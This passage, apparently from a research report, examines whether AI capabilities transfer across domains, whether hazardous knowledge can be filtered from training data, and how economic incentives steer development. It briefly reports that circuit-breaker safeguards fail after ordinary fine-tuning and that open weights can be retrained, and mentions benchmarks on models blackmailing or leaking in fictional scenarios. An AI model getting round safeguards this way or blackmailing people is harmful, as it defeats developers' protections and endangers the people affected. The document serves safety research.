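| Shopping website | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| Web search | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| Crafting game | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| Household tasks | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| Grid world | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

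Training in one environment raised scores by an average of 41 points in that environment and 3 points in the others. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 51 and 3 points. In both cases, the average gain in the other environments was less than a tenth of the gain in the trained one.

The grid world is an exception to the average. Training in other environments improved scores there about half as much as training in the grid world itself. It is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, so an agent doesn't need to learn its commands. In the household environment, where the agent has to know which commands will work, training in other environments slightly lowered the score on average.

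Much of what these agents learned may therefore have been how to operate a particular environment. Skill carried over well within one environment, where training only on the easy shopping tasks raised the score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Xi and colleagues link weaker transfer between environments to differences in background knowledge, in what the agent sees and in what it can do.

Some training environments also prepare agents better for unfamiliar domains. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents did better in new domains when researchers added small amounts of irrelevant information to the agents' observations during training. This suggests that a cluttered environment can teach an agent to pick out relevant information, which is useful in almost any domain.

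### Evidence from larger models

All these models are small by current standards, and transfer might be stronger in larger ones. The clearest evidence for that is in Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues' *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026). They trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult programming work, rose by 5.8 points.

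Ritchie and colleagues think the model became better at keeping track of a long task. After training, it reread less of what it had already seen, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of its code nearly doubled. Office work could plausibly help with programming in this way, because both require checking that the job is finished. The researchers acknowledge that the link to the structure of the office tasks is still a hypothesis. It is also unclear how much of the improvement from direct training 5.8 points would represent, because no copy was trained on an equal amount of programming.

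*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. The model's scores rose by 5 to 20 points on all six of the other coding benchmarks tested. It improved on tests released after the training data was collected, and on two tests that connected it to a different kind of software from that used in training. The 20-point gain is the least certain because it comes from solving five of 20 tasks instead of one.

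Here too, the improvement seems to have come from better working habits. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 checks. The trained model passed them all. However, Mehta and colleagues mainly read attempts at tasks that the trained model had newly solved, where better habits were likely to appear. They also tested only coding, so their experiment shows transfer within a broad field but doesn't show whether the habits would help with law or biology.

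Both studies come from Surge AI, which sells training data and has an interest in showing that a small amount of it brings broad benefits. Still, they are a reason not to assume that frontier models behave like the small agents in Xi and colleagues' experiment. A large model may already be able to use most tools and lack only persistence and care, which training on almost any task could teach. But size may not explain the broad benefits, since larger models in Hu and colleagues' comparison gained more in their trained domains than elsewhere.

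### Does better coding bring better hacking?

A model's hacking skill could depend mostly on its general programming ability. Repairing a program and breaking into it both require a model to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves, and test whether it is right. If hacking requires little else, developers can't make models much better at programming without also making them better at hacking. If hacking depends more on specialised practice, developers could leave that practice out of training.

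A developer's account of what it trained for would only partly settle this, because a general collection of coding tasks can include security work even if nobody set out to teach hacking. Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of the benchmarks in Mehta and colleagues' study, covers security alongside system administration, data science and other fields. Kimi's overall score on it rose by 14.6 points, but that score doesn't show how much the model improved at security.

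The cleanest experiment would be to remove security tasks from a coding dataset, train one copy of a model on the rest and another on the full set, and test both on finding and exploiting software flaws. I expect the first copy would still improve considerably, because programming is at least as closely related to hacking as it is to mathematics, and training in either programming or mathematics seems to help with the other. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, transfer was weakest on the hardest tests. General coding practice might therefore teach a model to find common mistakes, while the most difficult attacks would still need specialised training.

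### ARC-AGI and the difference between skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argues that skill is how well a system does a task, while intelligence is how efficiently it learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. Developers can make a system skilled by training it on enough data. If two students score 80% on an exam, one after five practice questions and the other after ten thousand, they have the same skill, but the first probably learns more efficiently.

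The ARC-AGI benchmarks use unfamiliar problems that need little specialist knowledge, in order to make practice less useful. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Under the benchmark's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

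Such a rapid rise could come from better general ability, since exploring, remembering what happened and revising a plan are useful in many tasks. It could also come from targeted preparation, because a developer can't train a model on the hidden games but can build thousands of similar ones for it to practise on. Under Chollet's definition, we would need to know how much relevant practice the model had, as well as its score, to tell which it was.

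On the original ARC-AGI, practice on similar puzzles improved scores, and larger models also did better. Cheng and colleagues' mixed training set included ARC puzzles and imitations of them. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.3%, while the three comparison models scored between 0% and 0.75%. At 32 billion parameters, their model scored 7.6% and the two comparison models scored 2.3% and 5.3%. We can't infer much about the jump on ARC-AGI-3 from these results, because the scores are so low and ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of test.

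Epoch AI has proposed a more general check, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. They could instead write new games after a model's release, ideally in a style that no developer had reason to anticipate. If the model did nearly as well on those, targeted preparation would be a much less convincing explanation.

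Chollet's distinction also matters for steering. A model could need separate practice for every skill, but very little of it. The separate-abilities view would then be correct, and a funder with a few hundred good training tasks might be able to advance a neglected capability. If each skill took millions of examples, the abilities would be just as separate, but steering them would cost much more.

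### What spending on training environments implies

Epoch AI counts developers' heavy spending on specialised data, including environments that imitate work in particular industries, as a sign that improvements in one skill don't automatically spread to others. Suppose a realistic legal task costs five times as much as a mathematics problem. A developer that wants a better legal model should buy the legal task only if it expects a mathematics problem to improve legal work less than a fifth as much as the legal task would. Paying high prices for specialised tasks would therefore suggest that developers expect weak transfer from cheaper ones.

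A developer may have other reasons to buy expensive tasks in fields such as law. Returns from mathematics may shrink after the first million problems, so that even an expensive legal task adds more than another mathematics problem. The legal task may also improve the model's work in other fields, as office tasks seem to have improved programming. Variety itself may help. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much faster returns from varying the environment, such as the format of a tool's output (a scaling exponent of about 0.28), than from adding new problems within the same environment (about 0.07). A developer that wanted one broadly capable agent would then buy many different environments, because what the model learns in one would help it in others.

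The spending is therefore good evidence against perfect transfer, but it doesn't show whether transfer is weak or moderate. If training on mathematics improved a model's legal work 40% as much as legal training does, many developers would still pay for the legal training, and their customers would still get a model that had improved at both.

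## Whether one capability can be built, or left out, on its own

Training on one skill often improves others, though usually by less than direct training would. Developers who want a single capability can build a system that does nothing else, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. To build a general model without one dangerous capability, they can try to keep the relevant material out of its training data.

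### The Bitter Lesson

In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge of a subject into their programs, and that methods that make better use of computing power have then overtaken these programs. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions, and used human ideas about strategy much less than many researchers had thought necessary.

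Suppose a method built on expert knowledge scores 70% on some task today and gains 2 points each time computing power grows tenfold. A simpler method scores 50% but gains 10 points each time. The simpler method catches up after two and a half tenfold increases and then pulls ahead. A researcher who compared the two only at today's computing power would choose the method that ends up worse.

The essay doesn't imply that one general model will beat specialised systems at everything, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to expect this. The chess program used a general method, search, but could only play chess. To expect a model trained on many tasks to beat one trained on a single task, one also has to assume that practice on the other tasks helps more than extra practice on the task itself.

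### The case for specialisation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best system for an important task will usually be one that specializes in it. Its four authors include Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models as a route to human-level intelligence. They accept the Bitter Lesson. They write that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein structures, but that the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

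Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people, who seem to be the best example of general intelligence, are good only at a narrow range of tasks that mattered in evolution, and don't notice the rest. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, whom ordinary chess programs beat easily. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, objects that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. The dispute has little bearing on steering, because a brain that is narrow compared with all possible tasks can still learn both law and chemistry, and that sort of breadth makes AI capabilities hard to separate.

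Their next premise is that resources are limited, so a system that spreads its effort over many tasks has less for each. How much this matters depends on how far effort on one skill improves the others. In the earlier illustration with three skills, if nothing spills over, a specialist scores three times as high on its own skill as a generalist does. If a sixth of any effort spills over to each of the other skills, the specialist scores twice as high. If one ability drives all three skills, the specialist has no advantage. These comparisons assume that both systems have the same total effort. A generalist with ten times as much would outscore the specialist even if nothing spilled over, because a third of ten is more than one.

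Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a program has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and must predict the next one. If every pattern of answers is equally likely, half of the patterns that fit the known answers continue with "yes" and half with "no", so every method is right half the time. This is a good argument against expecting one system to excel at everything computable, but the tasks people care about are not a random sample of all possible tasks. Law and chemistry, for example, both involve language and logic, so one method can be good at both.

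Negative transfer is a more practical concern. Training reduces the error on task A by moving the model's weights a small step against the gradient $g_A$, the direction in which that error rises fastest. The effect on the error for task B is roughly

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $g_B$ is the gradient for task B. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on A also reduces the error on B. If they conflict, the error on B rises. The training experiments described earlier found both effects, so negative transfer is real but far from universal.

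Some large models send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as a sign that even general models work best when their parts specialise. But the developers of Mixtral, an open model that uses experts, found no obvious pattern in which experts handled which topics. Even if experts did specialise by topic, a developer releasing the model would release all of them, because they are parts of one model.

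They also expect competition to remove systems that are too expensive or too inaccurate in the areas that matter. But competition can also favour general models, because one model can serve programmers, lawyers and students, and their combined payments can fund a much larger training run than any one group's could.

The argument gives good reason to expect a specialist to outperform a general model when budgets are similar and training on other tasks helps little. The argument is hard to test beyond those conditions, because Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general model could match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". They could explain a general model's success at protein folding this way.

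### Where general models caught up

An early test of building one capability on its own came in finance. In March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on about 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. It did better on financial tests than the open models Bloomberg compared it with. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. GPT-4 was not built for finance, but it outscored BloombergGPT on several of the same kinds of test, including multi-step questions about company accounts.

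GPT-4's lead over Bloomberg's model is weak evidence against specialising, because OpenAI almost certainly used far more compute. It shows that a large general model can beat a smaller specialised one, even on the subject the smaller one was specialised for. A model of GPT-4's size trained with Bloomberg's extra data might have beaten both.

Mathematics took longer. In July 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some. A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary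 language and within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each.

The 2025 models were still partly specialised. Google had given Gemini extra training on mathematical proofs, a collection of good solutions, and some hints about olympiad problems. Specialised systems also kept improving. In the same year Aristotle, Harmonic's system for producing formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems. The two approaches have moved closer together, and general models have since written formal proofs themselves, including GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two open Erdős problems.

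The olympiad results are also some evidence that specialising can produce a capability sooner. DeepMind's specialised systems reached silver-medal level about a year before general models reached gold. The comparison is rough, because the contests had different problems and the specialised systems had far more time.

### Where specialised systems have kept their lead

AlphaFold, which Goldfeder and colleagues use as their main example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks. The 2021 version relied on a design made for proteins and on comparisons with related sequences. AlphaFold 3, which followed in 2024, had a simpler design, relied less on those comparisons, and also covered DNA and other molecules. This fits the distinction between knowledge and focus, because the developers built in less knowledge of proteins but the system still worked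 only on molecules.

Weather forecasting is a similar case. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned from about 40 years of past weather, with no equations for the physics of the atmosphere. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. It had about 37 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as BloombergGPT.

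| Task | Main data | How developers check answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | Documents | Reference answers | A larger general model overtook BloombergGPT almost at once |
| Olympiad mathematics | Text and formal proofs | Human markers or a proof checker | General models caught up in about a year |
| Protein structure | Sequences and measured structures | Laboratory measurements | Specialised systems remain the standard tools |
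| Weather | Measurements on a global grid | Later observations | Specialised systems remain the standard tools |

Finance and mathematics differ from protein and weather prediction most clearly in the type of data they use. Developers already train language models on financial reports and mathematics because both are largely text, and training on other text plausibly helps with both. Text contains much less of the information needed to predict the position of every atom in a protein or the temperature at a million points on a grid.

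Checkable answers help explain why anyone could build the specialised systems in these four cases. A small team can train a narrow system if it has many past examples with known results, but it would struggle to train one for business strategy. Checkability can't explain why specialised systems kept their lead in only two of the cases, because answers are checkable in all four.

Demand probably matters too. Customers pay general-purpose developers for help with finance, and progress in mathematics attracts attention and research talent. Far fewer customers want a chatbot to calculate tomorrow's air pressure over the whole Pacific. If more did, developers might add weather records to their training data, and the specialists' lead could shrink. The four cases differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributes.

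A general model can gain a specialised capability by using a specialised system as a tool. An AI agent that designs medicines, for example, could send a protein sequence to AlphaFold and use the predicted structure. Funding better protein prediction would therefore also improve what general agents can do in biology, even if no language model's weights changed.

### Hazardous knowledge tends to rise with general ability

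A general model meant to lack one capability still has to learn nearly everything else, and it may learn the unwanted capability in the process.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely results on safety benchmarks followed general ability. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. The paper gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the first principal component of results on twelve standard benchmarks, which captured 71% of the variance. It then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

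| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
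| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge related to biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so tests such as ETHICS and TruthfulQA were hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability.

They did not count WMDP among these, because better models score worse on it. But a strong correlation, whether positive or negative, matters for whether capabilities can be developed separately. Models with more general ability knew more about hazardous biology, and the results for chemistry (−0.81) and cybersecurity (−0.86) were similar. So in the normal course of development, models gained hazardous knowledge along with other capabilities.

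As with the general factor, shared training text could explain this correlation. If some developers removed text about pathogens, the correlation would weaken, even with the same underlying technology.

Later studies have examined the same issue without exactly repeating the analysis. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Scores on capability benchmarks with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as closely as scores on those with the same label. Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had similarly found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and scores on the version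 of BBQ in which the text makes the right answer clear.

How closely a safety benchmark tracks general ability can depend on the metric. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of an AI agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge on MMLU. The share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16, though this figure had been 0.85 with the first nine models. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is not much larger, so their moderate correlations could also change with different models, while their correlations near 0.8 or −0.9 are less likely to change.

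Scores on tests of what a model tends to do follow its general capability less consistently than scores on tests of what it knows. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' ratings on a public leaderboard and a measure of how well they avoid unsafe behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. Developers may therefore be able to change a model's behaviour fairly independently of its ability. Removing its knowledge is harder because ordinary training supplies more of it each year.

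### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning one area of knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on ordinary web text and other documents, and the rest on versions of that data without most of the text related to biological threats.

O'Brien and colleagues use a filter with two stages. A search first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of technical words, which was about 8% of the documents used in pre-training. A small classifier can then check whether the flagged documents are about the unwanted subject, so that a page on coughing etiquette isn't removed just because it mentions pathogens. The strong filter skips the second stage and removes every flagged document. The weaker filter adds the classifier for the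 last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. Even when they used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

O'Brien and colleagues trained all the models on the same number of tokens, repeating a little of the permitted text to replace what they had filtered out. Any difference in the filtered models' abilities was therefore not due to a smaller amount of training.

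They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but not themselves dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

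| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When models rated each answer separately, filtering lowered their scores to about chance. On the multiple-choice version, the strong filter removed only about 8 of the 18 points above chance. The remaining points could come from clues in the options, which would mean the model knows very little about the subject. They could also come from ordinary biology that helps the model rule out wrong answers, which would mean it can work out some of what the filter removed.

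Filtering did little harm to other skills. The strong filter lowered the average on general tests by about half a point and MMLU by 1.7 points, while the weaker filter seemed to raise the average. Most of that rise came from a 7-point gain on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model guesses the last word of a story. Removing biology papers has no obvious way of helping so much with that task, so the gain may partly reflect chance differences between training runs. If so, such differences could also have hidden a real loss of a point or two.

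An average can also hide a loss in neighbouring subjects. Four of MMLU's 57 topics cover biology and medicine close to the filtered material, so a 10-point loss in all four would lower the average across topics by only 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately, and describe the effects on general capabilities as minor. But these models answered fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly. A filter might do more harm to a model capable enough to help with advanced vaccine research.

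In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, but did less harm to other abilities. It also worked better in larger models. In the largest, it hurt performance on medical text about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. This trend is encouraging, but it may not continue, because all the models were much smaller than leading commercial ones.

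### What a filter can't remove

O'Brien and colleagues asked the filtered models questions about hazardous information, with and without a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well with the passage. The models lacked certain facts but could still read and reason about the subject. A search tool could supply some of those facts, although the user could also find them without the model.

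Filtering training data also seems to work poorly against general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which developers filtered out toxic or other harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts because only a small share of documents contains them, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular set of documents.

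By the same reasoning, some dangerous skills will be much harder to filter out than others. Hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming that a developer could remove descriptions of particular attacks but would have to keep the code. Hazardous biology is easier to filter because specialised papers contain much of the relevant detail. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can leave out a body of facts, but it isn't evidence about broad skills.

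O'Brien and colleagues also trained the model on documents with deliberate errors about biological threats, expecting this to make it even less capable. Instead, the training often raised its score on the hazardous questions, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped it use clues in the test.

### Missing and restricted capabilities

A capability is missing if the model cannot do the task. It is restricted if the model could do the task, but its training makes it refuse or other software blocks the answer. A user may get the same unhelpful reply in either case.

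Further training can reveal whether a model lacks knowledge or is only blocked from using it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing when a hazardous subject comes up. The two gave similar protection at first. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but circuit breaking soon stopped working. Since this training had nothing to do with biological threats, it is unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken models the answers, so they must already have had the knowledge.

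Whether a skill is restricted or missing is a matter of degree, and how much training it takes to restore the skill is a reasonable measure. If a model regains a skill after 100 examples, but a similar model that never had it needs 100,000, the skill was restricted. If both need about the same number, it was missing.

By that standard, the filtered models largely lacked the knowledge. They withstood retraining on related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that it isn't a large amount in absolute terms. None of the defences they tried withstood every combination of attacks. A University of Oxford summary quotes Casper as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous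 capabilities", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

Most safeguards on commercial models restrict the use of a capability rather than remove it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. Some developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of a commercial model's safety comes from missing knowledge.

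Restrictions can still work while a developer controls access. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same research, points out that suppressing knowledge could plausibly work only if people use the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the monitoring and retrain it. The developer can't recall those copies, so leaving the knowledge out matters most for open models.

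A capability missing from a model may also appear later in a system built around it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several ways this can happen without any improvement to the base model. Users can spend more compute on each question, connect the model to tools, or give it access to restricted data. The paper cites a model with 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models by using extra compute more effectively. It also cites Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw. Testing only the model before release could miss abilities like these.

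Leaving a capability out, unlike restricting it, can delay its arrival, but only until another developer trains a model without the filter or someone supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could supply that knowledge selectively. A developer could train a model without certain hazardous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

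## What decides which capabilities developers pursue

Leaving a capability out of one developer's model only delays it until someone else finds it worth building. Whether anyone does depends mostly on how much money the capability would earn and how hard it would be to build with existing tools.

### How profit directs research

Directed technical change is the economic theory of which technologies firms choose to improve. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, developed a standard version in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). It has two groups of workers, each with its own technology, and firms put more research into the technology that promises more profit. Suppose the groups are laboratory scientists and programmers, and the technologies are AI tools for each. The value of an innovation for scientists, $V_S$, relative to one for programmers, $V_P$, is

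$$\frac{V_S}{V_P} = \left(\frac{p_S}{p_P}\right)^{1/\beta} \times \frac{N_S}{N_P}$$

Here $p$ is the price of what each group produces, $N$ is the number of workers in the group, and $\beta$ is the workers' share of the value of their output. The first term is the price effect, which makes a tool worth more if it helps to produce something expensive. The second is the market-size effect, which makes a tool worth more if more people can use it. The two effects often oppose each other, because workers with a scarce skill produce expensive things but buy few tools.

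In a made-up example, there are ten programmers for every scientist, scientists' output sells for twice as much as programmers', and $\beta$ is one half. The price effect is then $2^2 = 4$ and the market-size effect is 0.1, so an innovation for scientists is worth 0.4 times as much as one for programmers. If the research costs the same, developers will work on programming. Suppose a funder pays a share $s$ of the research costs for the scientists' tool. The return on each dollar of the developer's own money is then $0.4/(1-s)$ times the return on programming, so the scientists' tool is more profitable once $s$ exceeds 60%. If the number of programmers then doubles, steering developers toward the scientists' tool takes a subsidy of more than 80%, even though prices and the science have not changed.

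Prices don't usually stay the same, because a group that produces more has to sell it for less. Once the theory allows for this, the combined effect of relative numbers is

$$\left(\frac{N_S}{N_P}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one group's work can replace the other's. If $\sigma$ is 2, having ten times as many workers makes an innovation about three times as valuable. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it makes the innovation a tenth as valuable, because the price falls so far. A large market therefore attracts research only when $\sigma$ is above 1.

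The example treats the two tools as separate products, but one general AI model can serve both groups. Suppose training for either group improves the model for the other 40% as much as direct training would. Work on programming then earns $1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 1.16$, and work on science earns $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$, so a smaller subsidy of 31% is enough to change the developer's choice. But the funder also gains less from the change, because work on programming would have brought 40% of the scientific improvement anyway.

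There is some good evidence that research follows demand. *Directed Technological Change* (Acemoglu, 2014), a set of lecture slides, cites Amy Finkelstein's 2004 study of US policies that increased the use of certain vaccines. Clinical trials of new vaccines for the same diseases rose about 2.5-fold. Trials come late in development, so this is better evidence that demand can move existing candidates into trials than that it can prompt new ideas. In AI, Anthropic's early focus on coding is what the theory predicts, since coding has many paying users.

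### How fuel prices redirected car research

*Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) measured the response to prices more closely in the car industry, using firms' patents from 80 countries over several decades. It counted patents on internal combustion engines as dirty and those on technologies such as electric and hybrid cars as clean. Because fuel taxes differ between countries and firms depend on different national markets, the study could compare firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year.

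A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. A firm that would otherwise have filed 20 clean patents and 100 dirty ones would file 22 clean and 94 dirty. Clean patents would rise from 17% to 19% of its total, so the firm responds clearly but still works mainly on combustion engines.

Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence, meaning that past research influenced what firms did next. Firms that had worked on clean technology tended to continue with it, and to follow the research being done around them. This can make an early push more valuable than a late one. Suppose a field starts with 20 useful results and the stock grows by 10% a year. Adding ten results at the start would bring every later milestone forward by more than four years. Adding ten results a decade later, when the stock has reached 52, would bring later milestones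 forward by less than two years. But path dependence also makes it harder for a funder who arrives late to move an industry away from its established line of research.

The study gives some reason to think AI progress can be steered, but a fuel price affects what every driver wants to buy, often for years, whereas a grant usually reaches one team. Engines and batteries are also clearly separate technologies, so the result can't show whether AI capabilities are separate enough to respond in the same way.

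### Steering AI towards workers

In *Steering Technological Progress* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz apply this sort of reasoning to AI and wages. In their model, competitive firms choose the technology that maximises output. A planner who cares about poorer people might choose differently, because technology also affects who earns what. She would prefer to maximise output and then redistribute it, but the basic model assumes that she can't transfer income directly and can only tax or subsidise technologies.

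Their example of automation shows how much a change of direction costs. A fraction $A$ of all tasks goes to machines, which capital owners own, and workers do the rest. With an amount $K$ of capital and $L$ of labour, total output is

$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{A}\right)^{A}\left(\frac{L}{1-A}\right)^{1-A}$$

and capital owners receive the fraction $A$ of it. With invented values of 0.6 for capital and 0.4 for labour, firms automate 60% of tasks:

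| Share of tasks automated | Output | Capital owners' income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

Reducing automation from 60% to 50% lowers output by only 2% and raises workers' income by 22%. Reducing it to 30% lowers output by 17%. Output hardly changes near its maximum, so small departures from the most profitable choice sacrifice little, but the losses grow disproportionately as the departures get larger. If developers' choices work similarly, a funder could persuade them to adjust their plans fairly cheaply, but would have to pay far more to get them to abandon those plans.

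It isn't always obvious which technologies help workers. Ride-sharing apps made drivers more productive by reducing the time they spent looking for passengers, but Korinek and Stiglitz think this probably lowered drivers' earnings, because the supply of rides grew faster than demand. They also find that when workers have bargaining power, firms choose technologies that make workers easier to replace, because this can be more profitable even if production becomes less efficient.

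The model's most questionable assumption about AI is that society can choose $A$. Korinek and Stiglitz contrast navigation systems, which help people work as drivers, with autonomous vehicles, which replace them. On the single-ability view, this contrast might not last. If an AI system that can advise a doctor on a diagnosis is nearly able to make the diagnosis alone, the same progress produces both the assistant and the replacement. A tax could still affect which one hospitals use, but it would have little effect on which one arrives first. The basic model also has a single economy, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival country automates faster.

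An essay in Prospect argues that helping people has long been a practical alternative to pursuing general intelligence, and that it gave us the computer mouse, hypertext and the internet. These examples show that the approach can produce important technology, but the inventors weren't choosing between a tool and a machine that could do the whole job, since no such machine existed.

In a newer version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) conclude that steering helps more when a country's social safety net is inefficient. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering grow at first, but past a certain point they shrink, and redistributing income becomes the better policy. In an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests several ways to steer in the meantime, such as having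 governments tax labour less or consider the likely effect on jobs when they fund research. He accepts that these measures may eventually stop being enough.

### Is the order already fixed?

Barnett and colleagues claim that people have little control over the order in which technologies arrive, so they would expect such measures to achieve little. Besides the aluminium process, they cite the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran about a month apart in 1937, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day. They apply the same idea to AI, estimating that enough compute to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

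Simultaneous inventions are weak evidence about the order in which technologies have to be developed, because a prerequisite only has to come before the things that depend on it. Suppose two unrelated lines of research each have five steps that researchers must take in sequence. The ten steps can still happen in 252 orders. Luke Drago makes a similar point in *Technocalvinism*, the reply that Cosmos Institute published: making better shields doesn't require making better arrows first. Something other than prerequisites must determine which order occurs. Barnett and colleagues would say that economic incentives do, but those incentives include subsidies and taxes.

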